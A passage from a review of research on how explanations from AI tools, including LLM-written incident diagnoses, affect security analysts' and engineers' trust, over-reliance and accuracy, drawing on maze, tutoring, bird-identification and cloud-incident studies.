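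The most technical view has a different problem because its percentages are unclear. It assigns "92% confidence" to the sender's domain and 86% to the attachment. These can't be shares of one score, because they add up to 178%, and the example includes no other explanation of them. A Tier 3 analyst would have the same trouble with them as the SOC interviewee who could not tell whether a SHAP score of 0.18 was high.

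CORTEX also gives short explanations for urgent, severe alerts and longer ones when less is at stake. Rajhans proposes nearly the opposite, an interface that adds depth for more severe anomalies or when the user seems to hesitate, for example by moving the cursor slowly. A short explanation of a severe alert makes sense because an analyst watching data leave the company has little time to read, but there is also a case for a longer one because a mistake about a severe alert does the most harm. An experiment could compare analysts' accuracy and time under the two policies on the same alerts.

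CORTEX has probably not been tested properly. The paper includes a box in which analysts triage ten alerts with either basic explanations or CORTEX. With CORTEX, average time per alert falls from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, reported workload falls by 18%, and analysts' trust matches the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. A quotation in the box mentions a "pilot study", but the paper doesn't report the number of participants, the procedure or any statistical test. The box appears in a passage on how researchers should evaluate explanations, so it may only be an illustration.

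Even if the figures are real, they don't measure the accuracy of the analysts' decisions. Matching trust to the model's confidence is useful only if that confidence is well calibrated. No later test of the design seems to have appeared. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a different system with the same name, which uses a team of language-model agents to triage alerts. It cut false positives from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2%, but that result is not evidence about explanations that adapt to an analyst's tier.

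### Years on the job are a poor guide to knowledge

An adaptive system has to estimate how much each reader understands. Job tier and years of service may not predict this well, though they are easy to look up. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well language models recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, also tested a small group of people, many of whom had worked with such machines. Each answered 40 specialist questions about equipment faults.

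Working experience did not predict accuracy. The four people who said they had worked directly with chillers or air-handling units, the machines that cool and circulate air in large buildings, averaged 41.9%. Two of them listed chillers among the equipment they knew, but one scored 55% and the other 25%. With 40 questions each, two equally knowledgeable people would seldom differ that much by chance, although such a gap is less surprising between the highest and lowest scorers in a group. Another participant, who didn't name any equipment, also scored 55%.

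*DiagnosticIQ* attributes the low scores to the difference between being familiar with a machine and having the diagnostic knowledge of the specialists who write its fault rules. A technician may know how a chiller sounds on a normal day without knowing which combination of readings points to a refrigerant leak. The questions came from those fault rules, so they may also have failed to test the practical knowledge that helps people find faults in a real building.

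The participants did not see explanations, so the test can't show who would benefit from a technical one or be misled by a bad one. But it does suggest that basing the level of detail on years of service is risky. A technician with ten years of service but without deep diagnostic knowledge may get reasons that sound familiar but that they can't check, and may be less inclined than a novice to ask for help. It would be safer to let people choose the level of detail, or to base it on a short test of what they know.

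Access permissions are another reason to vary the detail. One analyst whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed sometimes couldn't see deeper explanations because of restricted access. A detailed account of how an attack could spread through a plant is also useful to an attacker. *AWARE-RG* (2026) explains how attacks and equipment faults could combine to cause a failure in cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. It limits the detail of each explanation according to the analyst's expertise and permissions.

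To fit an explanation to an analyst's technical level, experts approve a mapping between detailed facts about the system and more general descriptions. A language model then writes the explanation using only the facts available at that analyst's level. In an invented example, an engineer who maintains the controllers might read that somebody changed the upper limit stored in a pump controller, while an analyst from the office network team would read that an intruder could stop the cooling pump. Knowing what the plant would lose may be enough for the analyst to know whom to call.

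Describing a function instead of a part can even make an explanation more accurate. In the ventilation unit with cool supply water, the attribution pointed to the valve and the air flow, but both were reacting to a fault elsewhere. "The unit is failing to heat the room" would have been less precise but true, and the technician might then have checked the water as well as the valve. But the translation depends on the experts' mapping, and if that is wrong or out of date, the plain version will hide the error. *AWARE-RG* has been evaluated on one system and has not yet been studied with practitioners.

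### People trained in AI can be too impressed by numbers

Technical explanations may mislead even technical people. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) found in *The Who in Explainable AI* that training in AI can make people read too much into numbers. Their participants were 96 students taking an AI course and 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. None took part as operators.

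Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, the second only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third showed unlabeled numbers.

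The numbers were Q-values, which are the robot's estimates of how much future reward each move will bring. The robot picks the move with the highest value. Q-values can show which move the robot prefers, but not why. Suppose crossing the river now has a 60% chance of earning ten points, while waiting is certain to earn six. Both moves have a value of 6, since 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the numbers don't show that crossing is a gamble. Participants also didn't know which number belonged to which move.

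Both groups generally liked the robot that gave reasons, although the online workers did not clearly prefer it on every question. The more revealing comparison is between the other two robots, neither of which justified its moves:

| Which robot ranked higher? | People with AI training | People without |
|---|---|---|
| More understandable | Announced moves | Announced moves |
| More intelligent | Numbers | No clear preference |
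| Inspired more confidence | No clear preference | Announced moves |
| More deserving of a second chance | No clear preference | Announced moves |

The students found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand but still considered it more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign that it was following an algorithm, although all three robots used the same one. They also thought they could use the numbers to diagnose a failure, even when they had no idea what the numbers meant. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest value.

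People without AI training were impressed for other reasons. Some associated numbers with precision, and some took their own confusion as evidence of the robot's ability. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Users may rate an AI as competent even when they can't understand its explanation, so these ratings are a bad way to choose how detailed an explanation should be.

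Ehsan and colleagues measured participants' impressions and didn't have them decide whether to follow a robot's advice. The students and online workers probably differed in age and other ways besides their knowledge of AI. A SHAP chart is also much more informative than a row of unlabelled numbers, because it at least names the features. The study doesn't show how often a security analyst with a data science degree would follow a wrong verdict because of a SHAP chart, but it gives a reason not to assume this never happens.

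Knowledge of AI and knowledge of security may also have different effects. Roch and colleagues found that explanations lowered trust among people with cybersecurity knowledge, who had their own criteria for judging a domain. The students had no comparable knowledge of what the numbers should have been. Rajhans saw signs that novices accepted plain-language explanations without checking them, so making an explanation less technical doesn't protect people either. Both kinds of reader need explanations that include something they can compare with facts they know or can look up.

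### What workload changes

Analysts rarely give an alert their full attention. According to figures that Rastogi and colleagues cite, analysts at an average centre look at about 1,456 alerts a day. If each explanation took 20 seconds longer to read, the centre would need about eight more hours of work a day, or one more analyst on the shift.

Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, studied how people use an explainable AI when they are busy. Thirty participants controlled simulated drones and handled several tasks at once, one of them with an AI's help. Each participant worked under three levels of workload, with the AI-assisted task given either high or low priority. The AI sometimes missed events and often raised false alerts, and participants could look at explanations of its output.

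When workload rose, participants did worse on the AI-assisted task and relied more on the AI, especially if that task had low priority. Some of this reliance was sensible, since an assistant is meant to take over work when people are busy. But participants also checked fewer of the AI's alerts, even though the rate of false alerts was high.

Workload had no significant effect on how much people used the explanations, but the task's priority did. Busy participants checked fewer alerts but used explanations about as much, as far as the experiment could detect. Measuring success by how often operators open an explanation could therefore miss a drop in how often they check alerts.

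In a SOC, a close equivalent of the low-priority task is an alert that software has already marked as minor. Analysts are likely to give these alerts the least attention when they are busiest, so they could miss a real attack labeled "low severity" even if its explanation contained a clue. For such alerts, the fact that contradicts the label should be on the main screen, not behind a menu. This is an inference from a drone experiment to security work. All the participants also had explanations available, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help or hurt under pressure compared with the AI's answer alone.

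The experiment used what Alami and colleagues call Level 1 explanations, which give basic perceptual information. The levels follow a common description of situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on. The operator notices the relevant facts at the first level, understands what they mean together at the second, and predicts what will happen next at the third.

For the clerk's login, the first level of explanation includes the 14 failed passwords and the login from a new country. The second is that somebody has probably guessed the password, and the third is that the intruder can now read payroll mail and may try to redirect salaries. Feature attributions provide only the first level, so the analyst, who may have sixty other alerts waiting, has to work out the other two. The analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed mostly asked for the second and third.

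Each further level of explanation saves the analyst work but involves more guesswork. The failed passwords are in the log, but the redirected salaries are only a prediction, and the supposed intruder may be the clerk on holiday. A tired analyst could easily read all three statements as findings. The explanation should distinguish observations from inferences, which takes only a few words, such as "probably" or "not yet checked".

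Training may also help people cope with pressure. Alami's dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments* (2024), includes two controlled experiments and reports that training reduced blind reliance on the AI's recommendations. It also reports that explanations given during the task could train people as effectively as conventional guided training. An organisation that can't shorten its explanations might still teach people which part to read first.

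### One alert at three levels of detail

The payroll clerk's alert could be explained in the three versions below. Each answers the questions that arise at one stage, and analysts with the necessary permission should be able to open the other two at any time.

| Stage | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Triage | Possible break-in to a payroll clerk's account. At 03:12, somebody logged in from a country where the account had never been used, after 14 failed passwords in six minutes. Not yet checked: whether the clerk is travelling. Next step: look for a travel booking and call the clerk. If neither explains the login, escalate. |
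| Diagnosis | 03:06 to 03:12: 14 failed passwords, then a successful login. 03:12 to 03:21: somebody read the clerk's mail. A new rule forwards messages to an outside address. The failed passwords were variations of one that leaked from a shopping site. The detector used only the failed logins and the country; everything else comes from other records. Not yet known: whether the intruder reached other accounts or the payroll server. Next step: search for other logins from the same address. |
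| Review | Score 0.80; alert threshold 0.50. Starting score 0.10; failed logins +0.45; new country +0.25. From the usual country, the score would have been 0.40. Without the failed logins, it would have been 0.20. Also on file: the detector's version, settings and training data, which explanations each analyst opened before acting, what they decided, and what the investigation found. |

The triage version names the payroll department because an intruder there can do more damage than in most other departments. It omits feature scores because they wouldn't help the analyst decide whether to call the clerk. The diagnosis version separates the detector's evidence from the rest of the explanation, so that a Tier 2 analyst doesn't mistake a timeline assembled from several records for part of that evidence.

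The review version includes the technical record, which senior analysts told Rastogi and colleagues they needed for audits and legal reports. Rajhans also recommends logging which explanations people viewed before they acted. If an analyst makes a mistake, a reviewer can then tell whether the analyst had read a misleading explanation or had never opened it.

The scores are useful at this stage too, because they can show a Tier 3 analyst how an intruder could avoid detection. The same login from the clerk's own country would not have raised an alert, so an intruder could have routed the connection through a computer there. An analyst who notices this can change the detection rules before somebody tries it.

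## When do explanations lead operators to trust a wrong answer?

People seem most likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation offers a fluent argument but no quick way to check it. They are less likely to accept it when the explanation makes the mistake easy to see. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public, with some from tutors and doctors and very little from operators.

Security analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they would accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Using such a system could help if the explanations let analysts catch the extra mistakes, but it could hurt if they only make those mistakes more convincing.

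### Persuasion or the cost of checking?

Researchers have two main accounts of over-reliance. One is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, so they follow its answer without examining the reasons. The other, which Vasconcelos and colleagues defend, is that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain, often unconsciously, and check it when the effort seems worthwhile.

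A simple rule, which is not from their paper, captures the second account. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose an analyst thinks that an AI is wrong about one alert in 20, and that acting on a wrong answer would add three hours of work. Checking an answer is then worthwhile if it takes less than 180 / 20 = 9 minutes. An explanation can make checking faster by pointing to evidence that the analyst can look up in a minute. The same explanation could also make checking seem less worthwhile, because merely by sounding competent it can lower the analyst's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong.

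The two accounts still make different predictions. If the mere presence of an explanation persuades people, almost any explanation should increase over-reliance compared with the AI's answer alone. If the effort of checking matters, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem, and should otherwise make little difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no reduction because their explanations didn't make checking much easier. In one, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and listed the ingredients as its explanation. Checking the calories of each ingredient takes about as much effort as estimating those of the whole meal.

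### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how often people accept a wrong one. They ran five experiments with 731 online participants, using the maze task in which a simulated AI suggests one of four exits. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). To vary the difficulty of the explanation, they highlighted the AI's path on the maze or listed its steps in words beside it ("left, left, up, right, down"). Whenever the AI suggested the wrong exit, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path closely could see the mistake.

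| Change | Mazes | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, AI's answer only | Easy and medium | Rose |
| Highlighted path added to the answer | Easy and medium | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added to the answer | Hard | Fell |
| Written steps instead of a highlighted path | Medium and hard | Rose |
| Bonus for each right answer raised from 1 cent to 50 cents | Hard | Fell |

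In the hard mazes, the highlight had a large effect. If the published coefficients are log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the highlight as with it, with an interval from 2.4 to 16. The team had expected highlights to help in the medium mazes too. The estimate there also favored highlights but was too uncertain to establish an effect.

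Written steps led to more over-reliance than highlights, although both showed the same path. To check the written steps, participants had to keep matching words to squares. But written steps did not lead to more over-reliance than the AI's answer alone at any level of difficulty. This counts against the persuasion account, because adding an explanation that few people would bother to check did not make participants more trusting.

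The last experiment measured how much participants valued the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The software adjusted the lower payment until participants were roughly indifferent between the two options. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written steps, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. Each difference was worth less than two cents a maze, but both were in the direction predicted by the account based on the effort of checking.

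The team also tried to find out how low over-reliance could go. In one version for the hard mazes, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. They should have seen only about 45 wrong suggestions between them, so the true rate of over-reliance could still be a few per cent.

The blue path is impressive but hard to imitate in a SOC, because the software could colour it only by having the locations of the walls and using them to detect the AI's mistake. A security tool that could detect its own mistakes so reliably could correct its answer instead. A more realistic equivalent is a tool that marks contradictions between the AI's answer and another record, such as an alert about an "unknown device" that is listed in the company's inventory.

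The experiments are also a weak test of persuasion. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features that tend to raise trust. They always called the AI "the AI", described its answers as suggestions and gave no information about its accuracy. The written steps were directions and contained no argument, so it isn't surprising that they didn't persuade people. We can therefore infer little about a well-written paragraph of reasons from the finding that written steps are worse than highlights.

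### Reasons in text can be more persuasive than a highlight

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that do contain reasons. Their 95 participants (47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public) judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Under the guidelines they received, effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort rather than talent. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not. Depending on the condition, participants also saw its reasoning in text, highlights on the phrases it marked as meeting the guidelines, or both.

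Each participant judged 20 examples in each condition, and the AI was wrong about four of the 20. The table combines the published results for the two groups, weighted by group size.

| What participants saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| AI's label only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Label and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% |
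| Label and text | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Label, highlights and text | 78% | 12% | 75% |

The label alone raised errors on the AI's four mistakes from 53% to 71%, and adding text raised them by about six more percentage points. Text also reduced errors by about three points when the AI was right. Both effects of text were statistically significant, but the gain in overall accuracy was not. Highlights had no significant effect on either type of error.

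Text made people agree with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. If people respond to text the same way at other levels of AI accuracy, text raises their accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 65% of the time. This AI was right 80% of the time, so text raised people's accuracy by just over one point on average.

Participants spent roughly six or seven seconds on an example with only the label, and between ten and 13 with any kind of explanation, so they didn't simply skip the explanations. They used the extra time to read, but not to do the kind of checking that catches mistakes. This fits the persuasion account better than the maze results do. But people were probably persuaded by the argument rather than by the mere presence of an explanation, because highlights didn't increase over-reliance.

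Highlights reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not here, perhaps because a highlight in a maze shows whether the path crosses a wall, while a highlighted phrase such as "you worked hard on that" still leaves the reader to judge whether the praise is good enough. In three of its four mistakes, the AI also rejected good praise, and it may have found little to highlight in those cases.

The tutors relied on the AI less than members of the public did. Across all conditions, they made fewer errors when the AI was wrong (66% against 74%) but more when it was right (20% against 13%), and they were less accurate overall. Adding a text explanation to the AI's label still raised the tutors' error rate when the AI was wrong, from 66% to 75%. These tutors were 22 years old on average and no better than the public without AI, so they are a poor stand-in for an analyst with ten years of experience.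 But the result gives no reason to expect that professional training keeps people from accepting a wrong answer when its explanation is plausible.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for features of an answer that help people notice when it is wrong. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Those who didn't had often looked at sources or noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself.

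The team then ran an experiment with 308 American adults, who each answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers. An AI called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, meaning a paragraph of supporting details, and whether it came with three links to sources. The explanation did not necessarily describe how a model had reached the answer.

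| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answer correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The useful comparison is between rows. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as text did in the tutoring study. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as an aid for operators should.

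Some comments in the exit questionnaire fit the persuasion account closely. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer because it came without an explanation. They treated the lack of an explanation as a reason for doubt, whatever one might have contained.

Although sources helped, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people did click, they spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time after clicking, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who clicked rather than the effect of clicking. Even after a click, most answers were still wrong when Theta was, although the sources were real and generally accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might well have increased over-reliance by making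 the response look better supported.

A contradiction inside the explanation takes less effort to check because it requires no click. One of Theta's explanations, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Worryingly, participants still agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so some of this difference may be due to the questions.

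Based on the percentages in the table, showing sources alone leads to more correct decisions than showing sources with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, adding the explanation helps because people accept more of its right answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly about 74% of the time with both and about 69% with sources alone. Sources alone could still be the better choice where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as when an AI labels a real intrusion harmless.

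### When the answer is right and the reason is wrong

All of these studies test whether people notice a wrong answer. An AI can also give a wrong explanation for a right answer, especially if a language model writes the explanation without access to the detector's attributions. Papenmeier and colleagues (2019) varied the fidelity of an AI's explanations while people decided whether to publish tweets. They studied trust but not the role of expertise.

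*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) also examined the role of expertise. The 136 participants, many of them birdwatchers, first identified a bird in a photograph on their own, then saw an AI's answer with an explanation and could change their answer. A test of bird knowledge divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant saw 12 birds, three for each combination of a right or wrong AI answer and a correct or incorrect explanation.

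An explanation counted as incorrect if it did not fit the species the AI named. Some participants read descriptions, one of which wrongly gave a Cerulean Warbler a grey head. Others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, but the photographs showed three other species.

To measure the harm, Morrison and colleagues used relative AI reliance, the rate at which people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one:

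deception = switching rate with correct explanations − switching rate with incorrect explanations

If 60% switched after a correct explanation and 45% after an incorrect one, the deception would be 15 percentage points. The researchers calculated the same difference for relative self-reliance. "Deception" is a slightly misleading name for the first measure, because someone who rejects a right answer over its false explanation has read the explanation carefully but wrongly concluded that the answer is wrong too.

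The main result reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. This suggests that subject knowledge offers some protection, presumably because an expert can recognise the bird and ignore a bad description. Non-experts have little besides the explanation to rely on.

Chen and colleagues describe another experiment on visual decisions, in which most participants who saw a flawed explanation of a correct answer tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. Participants were more likely to question the AI when a picture and a text explanation conflicted. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, found that incorrect explanations reduced people's performance while they worked with the AI and left them with flawed strategies for doing the task alone afterward.

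In triage, a wrong reason could cause an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Suppose the detector correctly flags the payroll clerk's login because of the 14 failed passwords, but the alert comes with an unfaithful explanation that the login is suspicious because it happened at three in the morning. An analyst who knows that the clerk often works at night may reasonably close the alert.

### Explaining only when trust is low

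If explanations tend to increase agreement, a system could show them only to people who are inclined to reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they made an initial decision alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

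These trust ratings were closely related to what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each. One group never saw explanations, one always saw an argument for the AI's answer, and one saw that argument only when their trust was below 5. The results below are for problems on which the participant at first disagreed with the AI and had low trust, compared with the group that never saw explanations:

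- Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31%.
- The sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates fell by 9% to 38%.
- Accuracy improved by 10% to 19%.

The ranges cover the doctors and two groups of science questions, one with an AI that reported its confidence accurately and one with an overconfident AI. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell, so any increase in over-reliance was smaller than the reduction in under-reliance.

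Always showing the explanation worked less well. It made the doctors less accurate overall, and in one group of science questions it increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants saw so many convincing arguments for wrong answers that they stopped believing the explanations. GPT-4o had written an argument for every possible answer, so the explanations for the simulated AI's wrong answers were as fluent as those for its right ones.

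For people with trust above 8, the researchers instead showed a short text giving reasons why the AI might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause after the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance, even without an explanation. Some of the benefit of supporting explanations in the main result may therefore have come from waiting, because participants who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide.

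Another problem is that the comparison covers only moments of low trust, and the explanations could influence how often those moments occurred. If an explanation restored some people's trust, they would drop out of the low-trust results, changing the mix of people left. The gain across all problems was smaller but would be a safer measure. The results were similar in a later test with a real language model. When the system adjusted its explanations to people's trust, over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%.

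A SOC could not easily copy this design. Analysts would have to rate their trust after every alert, because the researchers' best method for inferring trust from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings. Hiding an explanation from analysts who trust the AI would also be a bad idea if they need it later for an audit. A tool could instead keep every explanation available and change what it shows first. For example, it could start with the strongest evidence against the AI's answer when a team has agreed with the AI all week.

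### Trust in security teams moves in cycles

Interviews suggest that security professionals' trust does rise and fall in this way. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people, including threat intelligence analysts, engineers who write detection rules, and heads of security. "Infobesity" means information overload. The paper describes trust as moving between deference and scepticism.

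University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an account of Singh's research that cites 32 interviews, adds that analysts' confidence in AI rises after visible successes and falls after errors or well-known failures. Colleagues and messages from management also affect this confidence. If so, whether an analyst accepts a wrong answer may depend less on its explanation than on recent events, and a convincing but wrong explanation would be most dangerous after a run of correct answers.

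The interviewees also described the work of reading confidence scores, attributions and records of where evidence came from, which Singh and Mulgund call "explanation load". *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* (Sivesind, 2026) reports a survey of 856 cybersecurity professionals, which likewise found that AI shifts effort towards verification. If people over-rely on AI because checking it takes effort, a heavy explanation load should make over-reliance more likely, since each additional score or record takes time to verify and an analyst may not be able to verify them all.

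Unlike laboratory participants, security teams may have to justify their decisions to auditors, lawyers or regulators, which gives them another reason to follow an AI. Singh and Mulgund found that this scrutiny shaped when people overrode the AI. Some organisations require a second opinion or written reasons for an override, according to the University at Buffalo account. These rules can prevent careless overrides, but they also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, since an analyst who follows a wrong answer can later cite the AI's explanation instead of writing their own.

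*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports more direct evidence from simulated SOC work, in which participants used an AI tool to triage alerts. The wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts both influenced behaviour, leading to over-reliance in some cases and persistent scepticism in others. This experiment is the closest to operators' own situation. It suggests that designers should test phrases such as "confirmed malicious" and "consistent with an attack" before choosing one, and should test explanations in a realistic sequence of alerts, because an analyst's response to one high-confidence alert may depend on how many came before it.

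### Would the other findings hold for operators?

The maze experiments, the experiment with Theta, the science-question study and half of the tutoring study used members of the public. The doctors, tutors and birdwatchers had relevant knowledge but did not run technical systems. Whether their results apply to operators depends on several differences between their work and that of operators.

Highlights reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, but they can do the same for operators only if they expose the mistake. This is more likely when the alert contains the evidence needed to check it, such as a phishing email with a mismatched link, than when checking it requires a phone call, as with the clerk's login.

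Text increases over-reliance only if operators find its arguments persuasive, and some may not. In the domain-blocking experiment, people with cybersecurity knowledge trusted the AI less after seeing explanations, but those explanations gave the AI's decision criteria rather than a fluent argument for its answer. Text did persuade trained tutors, and novices in the simulated triage study showed signs of accepting plain-language explanations without checking them. New Tier 1 analysts are probably most at risk, since they have the least knowledge to compare with an argument.

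Operators' incentives could either reduce over-reliance or increase it. A bonus of 50 cents was enough to reduce it in the maze tasks, and a missed intrusion costs far more than that. But the participants lost nothing by taking longer over a maze, whereas an analyst who spends ten minutes on one alert has ten minutes less for the others. If a manager judges analysts by the number of alerts they close per hour, checking carefully may count against them.

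The AI's mistakes are also unusually frequent in these experiments, and the doctors and science participants learned the right answer after every problem, which an analyst may not. Operators who work with a noisy detector see mistakes all day and may come to distrust even its good alerts. Those who work with an accurate triage assistant see few mistakes and may come to trust it even when it is wrong. They can also justify less time checking each alert. If the assistant is wrong about one alert in 200 instead of one in 20, the analyst who could justify nine minutes of checking can justify only 54 seconds. An explanation would have to reveal the mistake within that time.

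## Do diagnoses written by language models help engineers and analysts?

Diagnoses written by language models probably save time on routine work, and people reuse much of the text. It is much less clear whether the diagnoses lead to better decisions during a live incident. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial with 167 security analysts. Those who saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons correctly cleared more harmless emails, but missed many more of the attacks that the agent had wrongly labelled harmless. Most other studies asked people what they thought of the text, often after the incident was over.

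A language model takes logs, tickets or alerts as input and generates a possible cause or an account of the incident. This text contains the diagnosis itself, rather than a description of another model's attributions.

### One text can be wrong in two ways

Suppose a company's payment service starts failing at noon, and a language model writes, "The database has run out of connections. Errors began at 12:02, when the connection count reached its limit." The diagnosis is wrong if a faulty software release is using up the connections, because raising the limit would only delay the next failure. If the model picked the database because a past incident had a similar title, and added the connection count afterwards to support that choice, its explanation is unfaithful.

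A language model can name the right cause but invent the evidence for it, or report its reasoning accurately and still name the wrong cause. An engineer can check some of this if the model works as an agent that queries the monitoring tools itself, because the tools log each query. For example, the engineer can use the log to check whether the connection count reached its limit at 12:02, but not whether that reading led the model to its conclusion.

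Wrong diagnoses can be hard to recognise. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident in which machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. GPT-4 attributed the failure to outdated firmware and recommended an update. The real cause was a bug in how the operating system grouped the machines' processors. Firmware conflicts can break upgrades, so an engineer would have had no obvious reason to doubt the diagnosis.

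Experts can accept a wrong cause even when the right one is on the same list. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) tested a system that ranks possible causes of faults in self-driving trucks. In one case, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a forbidden drop. The system ranked the right cause third, and all four raters gave that cause a high score. One of them also accepted the first-ranked cause, which was unrelated to the actual fix.

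### Readable but often wrong

Microsoft researchers began asking engineers about generated diagnoses in 2023, using models that are now obsolete. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, trained several models on past incidents at the company. Each model received only the title and summary written when the incident began. The researchers then contacted the engineers who had resolved 50 recent incidents and interviewed the 25 who responded. For each of the larger models, the engineer picked the best of five suggested causes and scored it from 1 to 5.

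In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 twenty similar past incidents instead of training it on the company's data. Eighteen incident owners scored the root causes it suggested for 28 incidents.

| Study | Model | Correctness of the root cause | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RoBERTa, a small older model | 1.56 | 3.56 |
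| 2023 | Davinci, a version of GPT-3 (best of five) | 2.88 | 3.56 |
| 2024 | GPT-3 trained on past incidents | 1.72 | 4.34 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 with past incidents in its prompt | 2.47 | 4.72 |

In both studies, owners rated the text much higher for readability than for correctness. The clearest example is RoBERTa, which produced only 160 different root causes for 2,621 incidents, so most of its answers were stock phrases, but owners rated them exactly as readable as Davinci's. How well a diagnosis read was therefore a poor guide to whether an engineer should follow it.

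In the 2023 study, about 70% of owners still rated the models' overall usefulness at three or more out of five. One owner reported that a model had found a cause that the team discovered only in the review after the incident. Another worried that a wrong suggestion would make an investigation take longer.

The scores can't show which of these owners was right, because both were comparing the suggestion with a cause they already knew. An engineer in the middle of an incident has to decide whether to act on the suggestion without knowing the cause. For the failing payment service, an owner might give "the database has run out of connections" a 3, since the connections did run out. Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a partly correct suggestion with such a score would be tremendously helpful. It might be, if the engineer then asks what used up the connections. But it could also mislead an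 engineer into spending forty minutes enlarging the database.

The owners also chose the best of five suggestions, which they could recognise because they knew the cause. An on-call engineer would have to read all five and might choose the wrong one. Selecting the best suggestion may partly explain why GPT-3 models scored between 2.40 and 2.88 in the first study but only 1.72 in the second, although the incidents differed too.

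GPT-4 also depended on finding a similar past incident. Only about 19% of incidents had a very close match, and about 11% resembled nothing in the records. Engineers probably need the most help with unfamiliar incidents, but the method had the least relevant information for those.

### Would a confidence score help?

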